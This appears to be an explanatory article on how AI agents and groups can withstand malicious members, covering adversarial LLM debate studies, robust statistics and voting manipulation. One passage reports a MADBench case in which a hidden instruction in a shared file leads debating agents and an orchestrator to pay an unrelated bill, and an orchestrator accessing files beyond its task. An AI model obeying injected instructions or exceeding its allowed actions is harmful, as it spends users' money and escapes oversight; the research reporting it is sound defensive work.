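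An honest agent that is 0.95 sure of a correct answer will drop it for the adversary's answer, because the adversary's stated confidence of 1.0 is higher. Average accuracy fell less, to 37.1%, on a network with fewer links, where fewer agents hear the adversary directly. Lee and colleagues attacked stated confidence, not the classifier, so the 85.7% result still holds for mistakes by models whose activations the defender can read.

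In the paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent solves the problem itself, compares its solution with every answer it receives, and scores each answer from 0 to 1. It discards up to f of the answers that score lower than its own, reconsiders its answer in light of the rest, and repeats this for six rounds. Because the receiver assigns the scores, a sender's claims about its own confidence have no effect. On the same commonsense questions, average accuracy started and ended at 69.5%.

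Lee and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on competition maths with four honest agents and three adversaries. The honest agents started with every answer right, so they would have scored 100% by ignoring the other agents. Their accuracy fell to 10% with CP-WBFT but only to 93% with the new method, even though adversaries made up well over a third of the group. Weaker agents gained more from talking. On a set of 500 maths problems with one adversary, the weaker Qwen agents improved from 42% to 55%, and the stronger ones from 68% to 72%.

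A capable model can easily reject an answer to an unrelated question. A plausible wrong answer would be a better test of the scoring. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong answer.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) did use plausible wrong answers, though in ordinary debate without any scoring. One of three agents argued for an altered version of the right answer and never expressed doubt. The study measured how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on hard maths problems that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first. With Llama-3.1-70B, this happened on 13.6% of the problems without an adversary and 30.8% with one. With GPT-4.1, the adversary made almost no difference (8.7% without and 9.1% with).

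Replacing one of the two honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b cut the figure from 30.8% to 6.1%. Nilayam and colleagues attribute the drop to mixing model families, but gpt-oss-120b may just be better at maths than Llama.

### When one honest member is enough

Groups can tolerate more than one third malicious members in these tests because the questions have right answers that an agent can work out. An agent that can check an answer itself doesn't need to know how many members support that answer. Thirty members of the co-operative could send wrong answers, and the agent could reject them all and accept the right one from the thirty-first. It needs only one honest member who knows the answer, so n ≥ f + 1 can be enough.

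This is consistent with the impossibility proofs, which construct two situations that look identical to the agent but call for different decisions. A check lets the agent tell them apart.

The check has to be very reliable, though. Suppose it wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, independently each time. If thirty malicious members send one bad answer each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If each sends ten, the chance is about 95%. Members who learn which answers pass can raise it further by adjusting their next attempts.

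Language models are less reliable checkers. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, had a panel of models score ten answers to an exam question. Eight evaluators were honest, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one was malicious. The panel ranked a correct answer first, but it gave a wrong answer 83.0 out of 100 and another correct one only 55.6.

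A panel of evaluators can also include malicious members, so the question of how many it can tolerate arises again. Jo and Park combined the evaluators' scores with a geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the score sheets. They kept the eight honest evaluators and added malicious ones. A correct answer won with up to six malicious evaluators, but the malicious answer won with seven, even though seven out of 15 is a minority. This is probably because seven identical score sheets all pull the median in the same direction, while eight honest evaluators who disagree partly cancel one another out.

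A single judge from outside the group avoids this. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, added one malicious model to a pool of five and tried several ways of combining them. Routers, which pick one model to answer each question, had the worst losses. Their average scores fell by up to 35%, because a malicious model answers alone when it is picked. The largest average loss in debates was about 5%. The researchers then had an outside model score the first answers and excluded the models that scored lowest. Defences of this kind restored performance to about 95% of its original level on average, but only to 89% on a test of whether models refuse requests they should.

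*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, found a similar benefit from putting one agent in charge. Faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in teams with a boss and by 23.7% in teams where each agent passed its work to the next.

### Do stronger models resist better?

The number games used small open models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was old when Zheng and colleagues tested it. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what newer models can do. In its tests, five agents debate a question, then another model, the orchestrator, reads their responses and chooses an answer. Three of the five agents collude on the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would usually choose it.

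The researchers counted only questions that the group got right when nobody attacked it. The colluders made the final answer wrong on 28.3% of these questions with GPT-4o in every role, 6.9% with GPT-5, and 3.3% (two of 61) with GPT-6 Astra.

The orchestrator can overrule a majority because it weighs evidence. In one case, three agents had read forged documents and answered "Clarke", while the other two correctly answered "Clauser". The orchestrator compared their evidence and chose Clauser. The defence depends entirely on the orchestrator, which acts as a trusted collector. When Liu and colleagues gave malicious instructions to the orchestrator instead, every answer was wrong.

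Equivocation, in which an agent tells different agents different things, is the attack behind the one-third limit, but it did the least damage to the answers. With GPT-4o, three equivocating agents changed 5.7% of the answers, compared with 11.3% for three agents that each chose their own wrong answer. But unauthorised file access was most common under equivocation, occurring in 74% of tasks compared with 49% under collusion. At least some of this access came from the orchestrator, which saved its own analysis to a file although the task called only for an answer.

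Debate can even spread a harmful action that a single agent would not have taken. In another test, the task was only to update an address, but a shared file contained an attacker's hidden instruction to read an unrelated bill. A single agent read the bill and paid nothing. In a group of five, two agents first recommended paying it. After one round of debate, all five recommended paying, and the orchestrator sent the money.

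### Which group decisions can be checked

The co-operative's agent can check some claims against records that members don't control. If one member warns that a contractor has gone bankrupt, the agent can look the firm up in the company register, and it doesn't matter if thirty others deny it. The agent can also compare an invoice with the quote, or read the boiler's warranty.

The agent can't use the same kind of check to decide whether the co-operative should repair the roof this year, because the answer depends on what the members want. Even a perfect reasoner can't tell from an evenly split vote which side is honest, so a stronger model doesn't help and the counting limits apply in full. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) proves such a limit for agents that settle a verdict by counting votes. If f agents are malicious, the winning verdict must lead by more than f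 votes to guarantee that it also leads among the honest agents, because all f malicious agents may have voted for it.

Many decisions combine a question of fact with a question of what the members want. The agent can check whether the roof leaks, although this may mean paying a surveyor, but the members must decide whether stopping the leak is worth £60,000. If the agent separates these questions, malicious members can still vote against the repair, but they can't persuade the agent that the roof is sound.

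Some decisions look checkable but depend on information that members can falsify. The agent can compare a proposed meeting time with everyone's calendar, but members fill in their own calendars. A member who wants to prevent the meeting can claim to be busy every evening, and the agent will then correctly find that no time fits every calendar.

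## How far can malicious reports move an average, a trimmed mean or a median?

With up to fifteen malicious members, the co-operative's median budget stays within the range of the honest figures. But that range runs from £40,000 to £90,000, so the malicious members could still move the median a lot. Statisticians have worked out how far bad reports can move a result within the honest range.

They usually start from a contamination model that Peter Huber published in 1964. A fraction ε of the reports is bad, and the reports as a whole follow the distribution

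F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH.

F₀ is the distribution of the honest reports, and H is the distribution of the bad ones, which can be anything. In the co-operative, ε is f/n. Suppose F₀ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of £60,000 and a standard deviation of £10,000, so about two thirds of honest members name a figure between £50,000 and £70,000. The model treats the honest mean as the right answer and the differences between honest members as errors. This fits better when members are estimating a cost than when they want different things.

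### How many bad reports break each rule

If 30 honest figures average £60,000 and one malicious member sends £10 million, the mean is about £381,000. That member can raise the budget by any amount by adding 31 times that amount to an honest figure.

A statistic's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad reports that can push its result arbitrarily far. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, credit Frank Hampel with formalising the idea in 1971. David Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite groups in 1983, which *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* restates as the smallest share of reports that someone must replace to push the result past every bound. For the mean of 31 figures, that share is 1/31.

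A trimmed mean discards the k highest and the k lowest figures and averages the rest. With k = 3, the agent discards three reports of £10 million, but a fourth stays among the 25 figures it averages and adds about £400,000 to the budget. The breakdown point is therefore 4/31. Trimming 15 from each end leaves only the median, which has a breakdown point of 16/31. For large groups, Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) gives breakdown points of zero for the mean, α for a mean that trims a fraction α at each end, and one half for the median.

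The median resists malicious reports better than the mean does, but it is less accurate when everyone is honest and the figures are normally distributed. In large samples, its variance is then about 1.57 times that of the mean, so the median of 31 honest figures is about as accurate as the mean of 20. A group that expects few malicious members may therefore prefer a lightly trimmed mean.

The agent can also choose a different position in the sorted list of figures. Lecture notes from MIT, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), prove that the j-th lowest of n figures withstands j − 1 or n − j bad reports, whichever is smaller. The first limit applies to reports that are too low, and the second to reports that are too high. Suppose the co-operative worries mainly about overspending and sets the budget at the eighth-lowest figure, so that 24 of the 31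 members have asked for at least that much. Even 23 malicious members can't push this budget above the honest range, because the eighth-lowest figure can't exceed the highest of the eight honest ones. But eight malicious members can cut the budget to zero by all reporting zero.

A rule is location-equivariant if adding £1,000 to every figure adds £1,000 to the result. No such rule can withstand half of the reports being bad if bad reports can be either too high or too low. If 15 of 30 members send the other 15's figures plus £10 million, either half could be malicious, as with the evenly split vote. The rule would have to stay near both sets of figures, which it can't do when they are £10 million apart.

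Rules without that property can have a higher breakdown point and still be poor. If the agent picks the submitted figure closest to last year's budget, all 31 members would have to be malicious to push the result arbitrarily far, but a single member who wants no change can get it by submitting last year's figure. If the ballot accepts only figures from £0 to £100,000, nobody can push any rule's result arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point no longer helps the designer choose between rules.

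### How far the median moves before it breaks

Suppose all the malicious members in a group of thirty-one send figures higher than any honest one. As long as at least sixteen members are honest, the median is the sixteenth-lowest honest figure. That is the middle honest figure if no members are malicious, and the highest if fifteen are.

There is a general formula for large groups. Half of all reports must lie below the median, and those are all honest. If the median sits at quantile q of the honest reports, then (1 − ε)q = 1/2, so

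q = 1 / (2(1 − ε)).

For normally distributed reports, the shift is Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts a quantile of the bell curve into a distance from its centre.

| Malicious members of 31 | Where the median falls | Shift in standard deviations | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16th lowest of 28 honest figures | 0.13 | £61,300 |
| 10 | 16th lowest of 21 honest figures | 0.64 | £66,400 |
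| 15 | 16th lowest of 16 honest figures | 1.86 | £78,600 |

The formula is slightly inaccurate for a group this small, and the highest of sixteen honest figures would be nearer £77,700 on average. With either figure, the last five malicious members shift the result more than the first ten do.

Malicious members can shift the median with plausible reports. Ten reports of £70,000 have about the same effect as ten reports of £10 million, because both amounts are above the resulting median. A search for outliers wouldn't flag £70,000, because one in six honest members reports more than that.

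With reports that mild, the mean would do better, since it would rise by only £3,200. *Euclidean Distance-Based Flow Matching* (2026) similarly warns that the geometric median, a relative of the median for reports with several numbers, isn't guaranteed to end up closer to the truth than the mean, even though it resists extreme reports. But malicious members who know that the agent uses the mean will send more extreme reports.

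A cap limits how far they can go. Suppose the ballot accepts only figures up to £100,000 and every malicious member sends exactly that.

| Malicious members of 31 | Mean with the cap | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £72,900 | £66,400 |
| 15 | £79,400 | £78,600 |
| 16 | £80,600 | £100,000 |

The median is clearly better than the capped mean with ten malicious members and barely better with fifteen. Adding a sixteenth moves the median all the way to the cap but hardly changes the mean. A co-operative that isn't confident of an honest majority might therefore prefer the capped mean, as long as someone it trusts sets the cap.

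For large groups, no rule has a smaller worst-case shift than the median, as Loh shows in a short proof. Suppose the malicious fraction is 10/31 and the agent receives figures spread evenly on both sides of £60,000. The honest figures could form a bell curve around £53,600, with malicious figures filling in the upper side, or one around £66,400, with malicious figures filling in the lower side. Malicious members can ensure that the agent receives the same figures in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Any answer is wrong by at least £6,400 in one of the two cases.

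Recruiting more members doesn't help if the malicious fraction stays the same. With 1,000 malicious members among 3,100, the random error in the median is a tenth as large, but the median still shifts by £6,400. Peng and Neykov derived how both kinds of error behave all the way up to one half. If each member reports d numbers, each with standard deviation σ, the best possible squared error is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

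σ²d / (n − 2f) and σ²ε² log(e / (1 − 2ε)).

The first term is the random error of a smaller group. Each malicious member in effect removes two reports, their own and an honest one, so a group of 31 has the random error of a group of 25 when three are malicious, 11 when ten are, and one when fifteen are. The second term is the shift that malicious members can cause, and it depends only on their fraction of the group.

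Huber's model also assumes that the attacker doesn't choose whose reports to replace. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) describes a "full adversary" who reads all the honest reports before choosing which to replace. In the co-operative, such an attacker could hijack the accounts of the ten members with the lowest figures and send high figures from them. The median would then be the 26th-lowest of the 31 original figures, or about £69,200 instead of £66,400.

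### When each member reports many numbers

Now suppose each member submits a budget with 100 lines, such as lifts, gutters and insurance. Honest figures on each line vary independently, with a standard deviation of £1,000. Ten malicious members each overstate every line by £1,000. On any given line, one honest member in six would overstate by more.

If the agent takes the median of each line, every line rises by about £600 and the whole budget by about £60,000. If it instead adds up each member's budget and takes the median of the totals, the result rises by only about £6,000. An honest member who is high on one line is usually low on another, so honest totals have a standard deviation of £10,000. The malicious totals are £100,000 too high, but the median limits their effect.

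Going line by line therefore made the error ten times as large, a factor of √100. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that, in general, an error of about ε in each of d coordinates adds up to a distance of about ε√d from the true mean.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, breaks down at one half, like the ordinary median. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) proves that its distance from the honest mean is at most

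2(n − f) / (n − 2f)

times the average distance of the honest reports from that mean. This factor is about 2.2 with three malicious members of 31, 3.8 with ten and 32 with fifteen. The honest reports' own distance from their mean also grows with the number of lines, as √d.

*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives a case in which the geometric median loses that much accuracy. In the co-operative, the honest members would agree exactly on the insurance line and vary on the other 99. The malicious members would send ordinary figures for those 99 lines and a very high one for insurance.

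Each report in effect pulls the geometric median towards itself with the same strength, however far away it is. The malicious reports pull entirely along the insurance line. The honest reports pull mostly along the other lines, where their pulls cancel out, so they only weakly resist a change in insurance. If the result moves by t standard deviations, each honest report pulls it back with a strength of only about t/√(t² + d). With ten malicious members, the opposing pulls balance when insurance is about £5,400 too high. The plain median of the insurance line would have been exactly right, because 21 of the 31 figures are identical.

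Better rules exist, but some take too long to compute. One is the Tukey median, another extension of the median to many dimensions. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) note in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* that it has the best possible error for normally distributed data but is NP-hard to compute. In 2016, two groups independently found fast methods that avoid most of the loss of accuracy.

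The filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues designed uses the fact that a small group of bad reports can move the mean a long way only if many of them lie far out in the same direction. They then increase the spread of the reports in that direction. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard reports that are obviously too far away.
2. Find the direction in which the remaining reports vary most. Mathematically, this is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and it can be any weighted combination of the lines.
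3. If the reports vary no more in that direction than honest reports would, return their mean.
4. Otherwise, remove the reports that lie furthest out in that direction, and go back to step 2.

In the 100-line example, the attack is visible in the direction that gives all lines equal weight. The malicious reports are ten standard deviations from the honest centre in that direction, and they raise the variance to about 22 times that of the honest reports alone. For normally distributed reports, the filter's error depends on ε but not on the number of lines.

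Lai and colleagues reduce the influence of distant reports, then split the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. Bad reports can't have shifted the mean much in the low-variance half, so the algorithm uses the mean there and repeats the process on the other half. When only one direction remains, it takes the median. The error grows with √(log d). For 100 lines, √(log d) is about 2, while √d is 10.

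These methods need far more data than a housing co-operative has. With 100 lines and a tenth of the reports malicious, the filter's guarantee needs roughly 10,000 reports. An agent that combines ratings from a large platform could have that many, but one serving 31 neighbours could not. Peng and Neykov's first term is proportional to d / (n − 2f), so no algorithm can remove this problem entirely.

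The agent also needs to know how much honest reports normally vary, or it can't tell when the spread is too large. Oliveira and colleagues report that, without this knowledge, filtering methods have an extra error proportional to √ε, and that evidence suggests no fast algorithm can do better without much more data. If 1% of reports are malicious, √ε is 0.1, ten times as large as ε. A block of honest members with shared tastes could also create the kind of spread the filter removes.

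Oliveira and colleagues' own methods give each report a weight and repeatedly lower the weights of reports that increase the spread. The methods don't require knowing how heavy the tails of the honest distribution are, but their guarantees hold only up to one third malicious reports. Above that, an algorithm of this kind can settle on weights arbitrarily far from the best ones, and the researchers' simulations showed the same threshold. The threshold comes from the method of calculation, not from equivocation. The guarantee also needs a safety margin, which greatly reduces the number of malicious members it covers in a small group. For 31 members and 95% confidence, it covers at most four.

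### When most reports are malicious

Once half of the reports may be malicious, the agent can't guarantee a single good answer. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that the agent can still guarantee a short list containing at least one good answer. They call this list-decodable learning.

For example, suppose 31 members each send one budget figure, and only ten members are honest. When the figures are sorted, the honest ones and any malicious ones between them fill at least ten places in a row. Any ten places in a row include the 10th, 20th or 30th, so at least one of those three figures lies within the honest range, whatever the other 21 members send. With sixteen honest members, the 16th figure, which is the median, always lies within the honest range.

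Charikar and colleagues use clustering for reports that contain many numbers. Malicious reports that resemble the honest ones can't shift the answer much, and those that differ a lot form separate clusters, each of which can supply its own candidate answer. If a fraction α of the reports is honest, one of the candidates is within about σ/√α of the honest mean, ignoring logarithmic factors. This error doesn't grow as reports contain more numbers.

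An agent can use only one budget, though, so somebody has to choose from the list of three. If the same 31 members vote on it, the 21 malicious ones will choose, because they are the majority. A list is useful when the agent reports to someone outside the group, such as an auditor who can recognise a sensible budget but doesn't have time to prepare one.

The other option is to use a small set of reports that the agent knows to be honest. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and estimate that the number of trusted reports needed to choose among m candidates is proportional to log m. If the three candidates are £0, £58,000 and £10 million, one trusted figure of £65,000 is enough to select £58,000.

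The trusted reports must come from the same distribution as the honest ones. For an estimate of what the roof will cost, they could be quotes from independent surveyors. It's much harder to verify what members want. Checking identities doesn't help, because a saboteur can be a genuine resident. Taking the trusted reports from three of the treasurer's friends would show only what the treasurer's friends want.

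Later work has made the candidates more accurate, but the lists become very long. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that for normally distributed reports, a list can contain an answer within any chosen distance of the honest mean, however many numbers each report has. The smallest such list has about

exp(log²(1/α) / (distance)²)

candidates, with a constant factor in the exponent and the distance measured in standard deviations. Halving the distance therefore raises the length of the list to the fourth power, so a list of ten becomes a list of 10,000. Nobody would read that, but a program could test the candidates against trusted reports.

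The number of trusted reports needed for this doesn't depend on how many numbers each report contains. For a budget with thousands of lines, the agent therefore needs far fewer trusted reports than if it used them alone, because that number would grow in proportion to the number of lines. For a single repair budget, it needs about as many either way, and an agent with enough trusted figures to reach that accuracy could average them and ignore everyone else.

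## What changes when honest members want different things?

Robust averages treat differences between honest members as errors, but when members want different things, the agent should take those differences into account.

Suppose 28 members want to spend £2,000 on the lift next year, and three wheelchair users want to spend £20,000 to make it reliable. The mean is about £3,700. A trimmed mean that discards the three highest and three lowest figures is £2,000, the same as if the wheelchair users had sent nothing. The trimming is meant to stop malicious members, but three of them could send the same figures as the wheelchair users, for example to get work for a friend in the lift trade.

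The same problem arises in federated learning, where many devices or organisations (clients) train one model by sending updates to a server instead of sharing their data. Some systems deliberately give more weight to clients that the current model serves badly, so an honest client with unusual data sends a larger update than others. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the server can't use size alone to tell such an update from one that a malicious client has inflated. Its method uses a small set of trusted, labelled data to separate them.

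Malicious input can also look ordinary. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model less fair while keeping its accuracy close to normal, using updates that fall within the range of honest ones. Defences based on distance miss these attacks because distance doesn't measure fairness. A rule that removes outliers can therefore exclude an honest minority while keeping the attacker.

### An error floor that rises with diversity

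A better rule can't fully solve this. Suppose 21 members ask for a repair budget of £60,000, and ten ask for £81,000 because they also want a ramp at the front door. The co-operative wants to use the average of the honest members' figures, and up to ten members may be malicious.

- If the ten who asked for the ramp are malicious, the right budget is £60,000.
- If they are honest and ten of the others are malicious, the honest members are the ten who want the ramp and eleven who don't. Their average is £70,000.

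The agent receives the same 31 figures in both cases. Its safest choice is £65,000, which is wrong by £5,000 either way. The median is £60,000, so choosing it would give the ramp's supporters nothing in either case.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of argument into a general limit in *Robust Distributed Learning*. In their setting, n workers train a model through a central server, and f of them are malicious. The server tries to minimise the honest workers' average loss, where a worker's loss measures how badly the model θ fits that worker's data. In the co-operative, θ would be the budget, and a member's loss would be how unhappy the budget makes that member.

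Each worker sends a gradient gᵢ(θ), which gives the direction and strength of the change that would suit its data. Allouah and colleagues limit how far the honest gradients may differ from their average, ḡ(θ). For every θ,

average of ‖gᵢ(θ) − ḡ(θ)‖² over honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ(θ)‖².

G limits how much honest workers disagree at the θ that is best for them as a group, where ḡ is zero. B limits how fast their disagreement grows as θ moves away from that point. The server can guarantee a useful result only if

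f/n < 1 / (2 + B²).

Even then, in the worst case, the honest workers' average loss exceeds its minimum by at least

(1/8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G²,

where μ measures how sharply their average loss rises around its minimum.

For a budget, suppose each member's loss is half the squared distance between the budget and the figure that member wants. Then μ is 1, B is 0 and G is the standard deviation of the honest figures. The limit on f is one half again, but the budget can be wrong by at least

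(G/2) × √(f / (n − 2f)).

In the second ramp case, the honest figures have a standard deviation of about £10,500, and the formula gives the same £5,000. If the standard deviation is £10,000, the error is at least £1,700 with three malicious members, £4,800 with ten and £19,400 with fifteen. If all the honest members want the same budget, G is zero and the minimum error is also zero.

Members who are only estimating a cost can reduce G by getting more quotes, which brings the honest figures closer together and leaves malicious members less room to influence the result. Allouah and colleagues note that reducing noise helps much less when honest workers have different data. Similarly, ten members who want a ramp will still want one however many quotes the group gets.

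### When some members care more than others

B matters when members differ in how strongly they feel. It lowers the breakdown point to below one half.

Suppose ten members care strongly about having a high budget, ten care just as strongly about having a low one, and eleven hardly mind. If the first camp is malicious, the low figure is best for the honest members, because the eleven barely care. If the second camp is malicious, the high figure is best. The agent can't tell which camp is honest, and their figures can be any distance apart, so no rule can tolerate ten malicious members out of 31. This matches the formula, since B² is 11/10 in this example and 1/(2 + 1.1) = 10/31.

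Allouah and colleagues also saw rules fail early in practice. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using ten honest workers, each with images of only one digit, and up to nine malicious workers who reversed their updates. All four robust rules they tried, including the trimmed mean and the geometric median, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were malicious, which here means four or more. They also proved that a robust form of gradient descent can come within a constant factor of the error floor, but they knew of no rule that works all the way up to 1/(2 + B²).

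### Sincere members may not vote sincerely

With named options, members can have reason to misreport what they want. Suppose twelve members prefer contractor A, twelve prefer B and seven prefer C, and ties go to the firm listed first, so A wins. If one of C's supporters prefers B to A, they can vote for B instead and make B win by 13 votes to 12.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that changing the voting rule can't remove this temptation. It applies to any rule that can elect at least three different candidates and isn't a dictatorship, in which one voter always decides (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, 2012). Under every such rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting.

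The theorem doesn't cover yes/no votes, or budgets where each member wants the result to be as close as possible to a preferred figure. Under the median, a member who wants £60,000 gains nothing by sending £90,000. If the median is below £60,000, either figure leaves it unchanged. If it is at or above £60,000, the higher figure can only push it further up.

A similar idea applies to training AI models on several people's preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) chooses the model's behaviour using cautious estimates of the median reward across the people who gave feedback. This limits what anyone can gain by misreporting, but the paper shows an inherent trade-off between discouraging misreporting and giving people what they want.

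### How large a coalition has to be

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, studied how many insincere voters must coordinate to change a result in a large group whose honest members vote independently and at random. They looked at scoring rules, which give each candidate points according to its place on each ballot. A coalition much smaller than √n, where n is the number of voters, almost never changes the winner. A coalition much larger than √n, but still a tiny fraction of the group, can almost always choose between candidates that are tied on average, but it can't stop a clear favourite.

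The √n comes from random votes cancelling out. If 10,000 members each toss a coin to vote yes or no, the margin between the two sides has a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100. A coalition that votes together decides the result whenever the margin among the other members is smaller than the coalition.

The table gives the chance that a coalition gets the result it wants when everyone else tosses a coin. With no coalition the chance would be 50%.

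| Malicious members of 31 | Chance | Malicious members of 10,000 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 10 | 54% |
| 3 | 71% | 50 | 69% |
| 6 | 89% | 100 | 84% |
| 10 | 99% | 200 | 98% |

Six members are 19% of the co-operative, but 100 members are only 1% of the larger group. So a fraction that is safe in a small group may be far too high in a large one.

Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the √n result beyond scoring rules to a class so broad that they knew of no commonly studied rule outside it. Mossel and colleagues later proved that the power of a coalition of size c√n increases smoothly with c, without a sudden threshold. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, had already found a smooth rise in experiments with single transferable voting, which eliminates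 the weakest candidates one by one and transfers their votes.

*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) lets members have different voting probabilities, as long as their votes are independent. For many common rules in a group of n, the highest chance that a coalition of size B can change the result is proportional to B/√n until B reaches about √n, so each extra member adds about the same amount up to that point. In the coin-tossing group of 10,000, the first few malicious members each add about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of getting their way.

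Making the last-placed option win is harder than changing the winner at all. Xia found that, for most scoring rules with m options, the chance that B manipulators among n members can do it is proportional to (B/√n)^(m−1). Ignoring constant factors, ten manipulators among 10,000 members choosing between three options have about a 1% chance of making the last-placed option win, compared with 10% for changing the winner.

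### Reconciling √n with one half

The number of malicious members a majority vote can withstand depends on how much the honest members agree. When they all agree, the limit is one half, so a vote among 10,000 members can withstand 4,999 malicious ones. When they are evenly divided, the limit is √n, and the coin-tossing example suggests that 200 malicious members nearly always get their way.

Most votes fall somewhere in between. Suppose a share p of the honest members vote yes and every malicious member votes no. Yes wins if the honest margin, (2p − 1)(n − f), is larger than f, which means

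f/n < 1 − 1/(2p).

| Honest members voting yes | Malicious fraction must be below | Withstood by 31 | Withstood by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 15 | 4,999 |
| 90% | 44% | 13 | 4,444 |
| 75% | 33% | 10 | 3,333 |
| 60% | 17% | 5 | 1,666 |
| 51% | 2% | 0 | 196 |

At 50% the formula gives zero. A coalition then has to overcome only the random margin, which is about √n votes.

Real electorates are rarely so evenly split. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-tossing model on US and European elections and rejected it. They found that among n voters, one vote's chance of being decisive is roughly proportional to 1/n, rather than 1/√n as the model predicts. This suggests that typical margins, and the coalitions needed to overturn them, grow in proportion to the electorate.

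For example, suppose honest support for a proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. A coalition of 100 among 10,000 members would then decide about 5% of votes. If each honest member instead voted by coin toss, the coalition would decide 68% of votes and be on the winning side in half of the rest, which gives the 84% in the first table.

This is reassuring about an average vote, but an agent that asks its members many questions will sometimes ask one that divides them evenly, and a coalition of 100 can then be enough to decide the outcome.

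### Whether another yes/no rule does better

When honest members are divided on a yes/no question, some voting rules resist a malicious coalition better than a simple majority does. One is a nested vote, in which members vote in groups of three, the results of three groups become the votes at the next level, and so on up to a single result. If honest members vote by coin toss, a coalition needs about n^0.63 of the n members to have much effect, compared with n^0.5 for a simple majority.

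However, the nested vote does much worse when honest members agree. A group of 6,561 has eight levels, and a coalition needs to win only two of every three votes at each level. So 2⁸ = 256 well-placed members, less than 4% of the group, can always outvote everyone else. A simple majority vote would withstand a coalition of up to 3,280.

*The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (Kahn, Kalai and Linial, 1988) proves a limit for every balanced yes/no rule, meaning one that is equally likely to produce yes or no when all n members vote by tossing a coin. Some coalition of n/log n members, up to a constant factor, can almost certainly get the answer it wants. If the coalition's chance of failure has to shrink to zero as the group grows, the coalition must also be larger by a factor that increases with n, although this factor can increase as slowly as one likes.

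In the proof, an attacker recruits the coalition one member at a time. A member's influence is the chance that changing their vote would change the result when everyone else votes by coin toss. Kahn and colleagues showed that at least one member has an influence of order (log n)/n. If that member always votes yes, the chance of a yes result rises by half the member's influence. The attacker then repeats the step with the most influential remaining member. Raising the chance of a yes result from 50% to nearly 100% takes about n/log n recruits.

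With base-2 logarithms and the constant ignored, n/log n is about 6 for 31 members, 750 for 10,000 and 50,000 for a million. As a fraction of the group, this falls slowly, from 20% to 7.5% and then 5%. The constant could change these figures a lot, so they aren't usable as thresholds.

The limit of one half still applies when honest members agree, because the theorem assumes that their votes are coin tosses. The theorem also shows only that some coalition of this size exists. In a simple majority vote, the attacker can recruit any members, but in a nested vote the attacker has to recruit particular ones.

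Kahn and colleagues' limit is close to the best possible, since Ajtai and Linial showed in 1993 that some rules withstand coalitions of order n/(log n)². Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, cite this result and extend the theory to ballots that can contain any amount of information, such as a ranking or a number. They prove that a coalition of order n/√(log n) can always force at least one of the two results, though it may not be the one the coalition wants.

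Suppose any member of a group of n can veto a payment, and each honest member independently objects with probability 1/n. If all members are honest, the payment goes through about 37% of the time. One malicious member can always block it, but even a fairly large coalition can't force it through, because any of the remaining members may still object.

### Limiting each member's influence

A designer who relies on a maximum f has to guess how many members are malicious and how far the honest ones agree. The agent can instead limit how much any one member can change the result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) calls a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing one member's input never changes any option's score by more than L. Under such a rule, f malicious members can shift a score by at most f × L, for any f.

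This is especially useful when each member scores only a few of many options. Suppose the co-operative lists 300 possible repairs, and only one member, who is malicious, scores the bicycle shed. The shed's mean and median scores are both whatever that member chose. The median isn't resilient even when everyone takes part. If fifteen members score a repair 0 and fifteen score it 10, the last member can set the median to either score.

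The paper's alternative is a quadratically regularised median. If k members score an option and their scores are θ₁ to θₖ, the result is the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + … + |z − θₖ|.

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each member can move the result against that pull by at most L. With L = 0.1, one member who gives a score of 10 raises the result to only 0.1.

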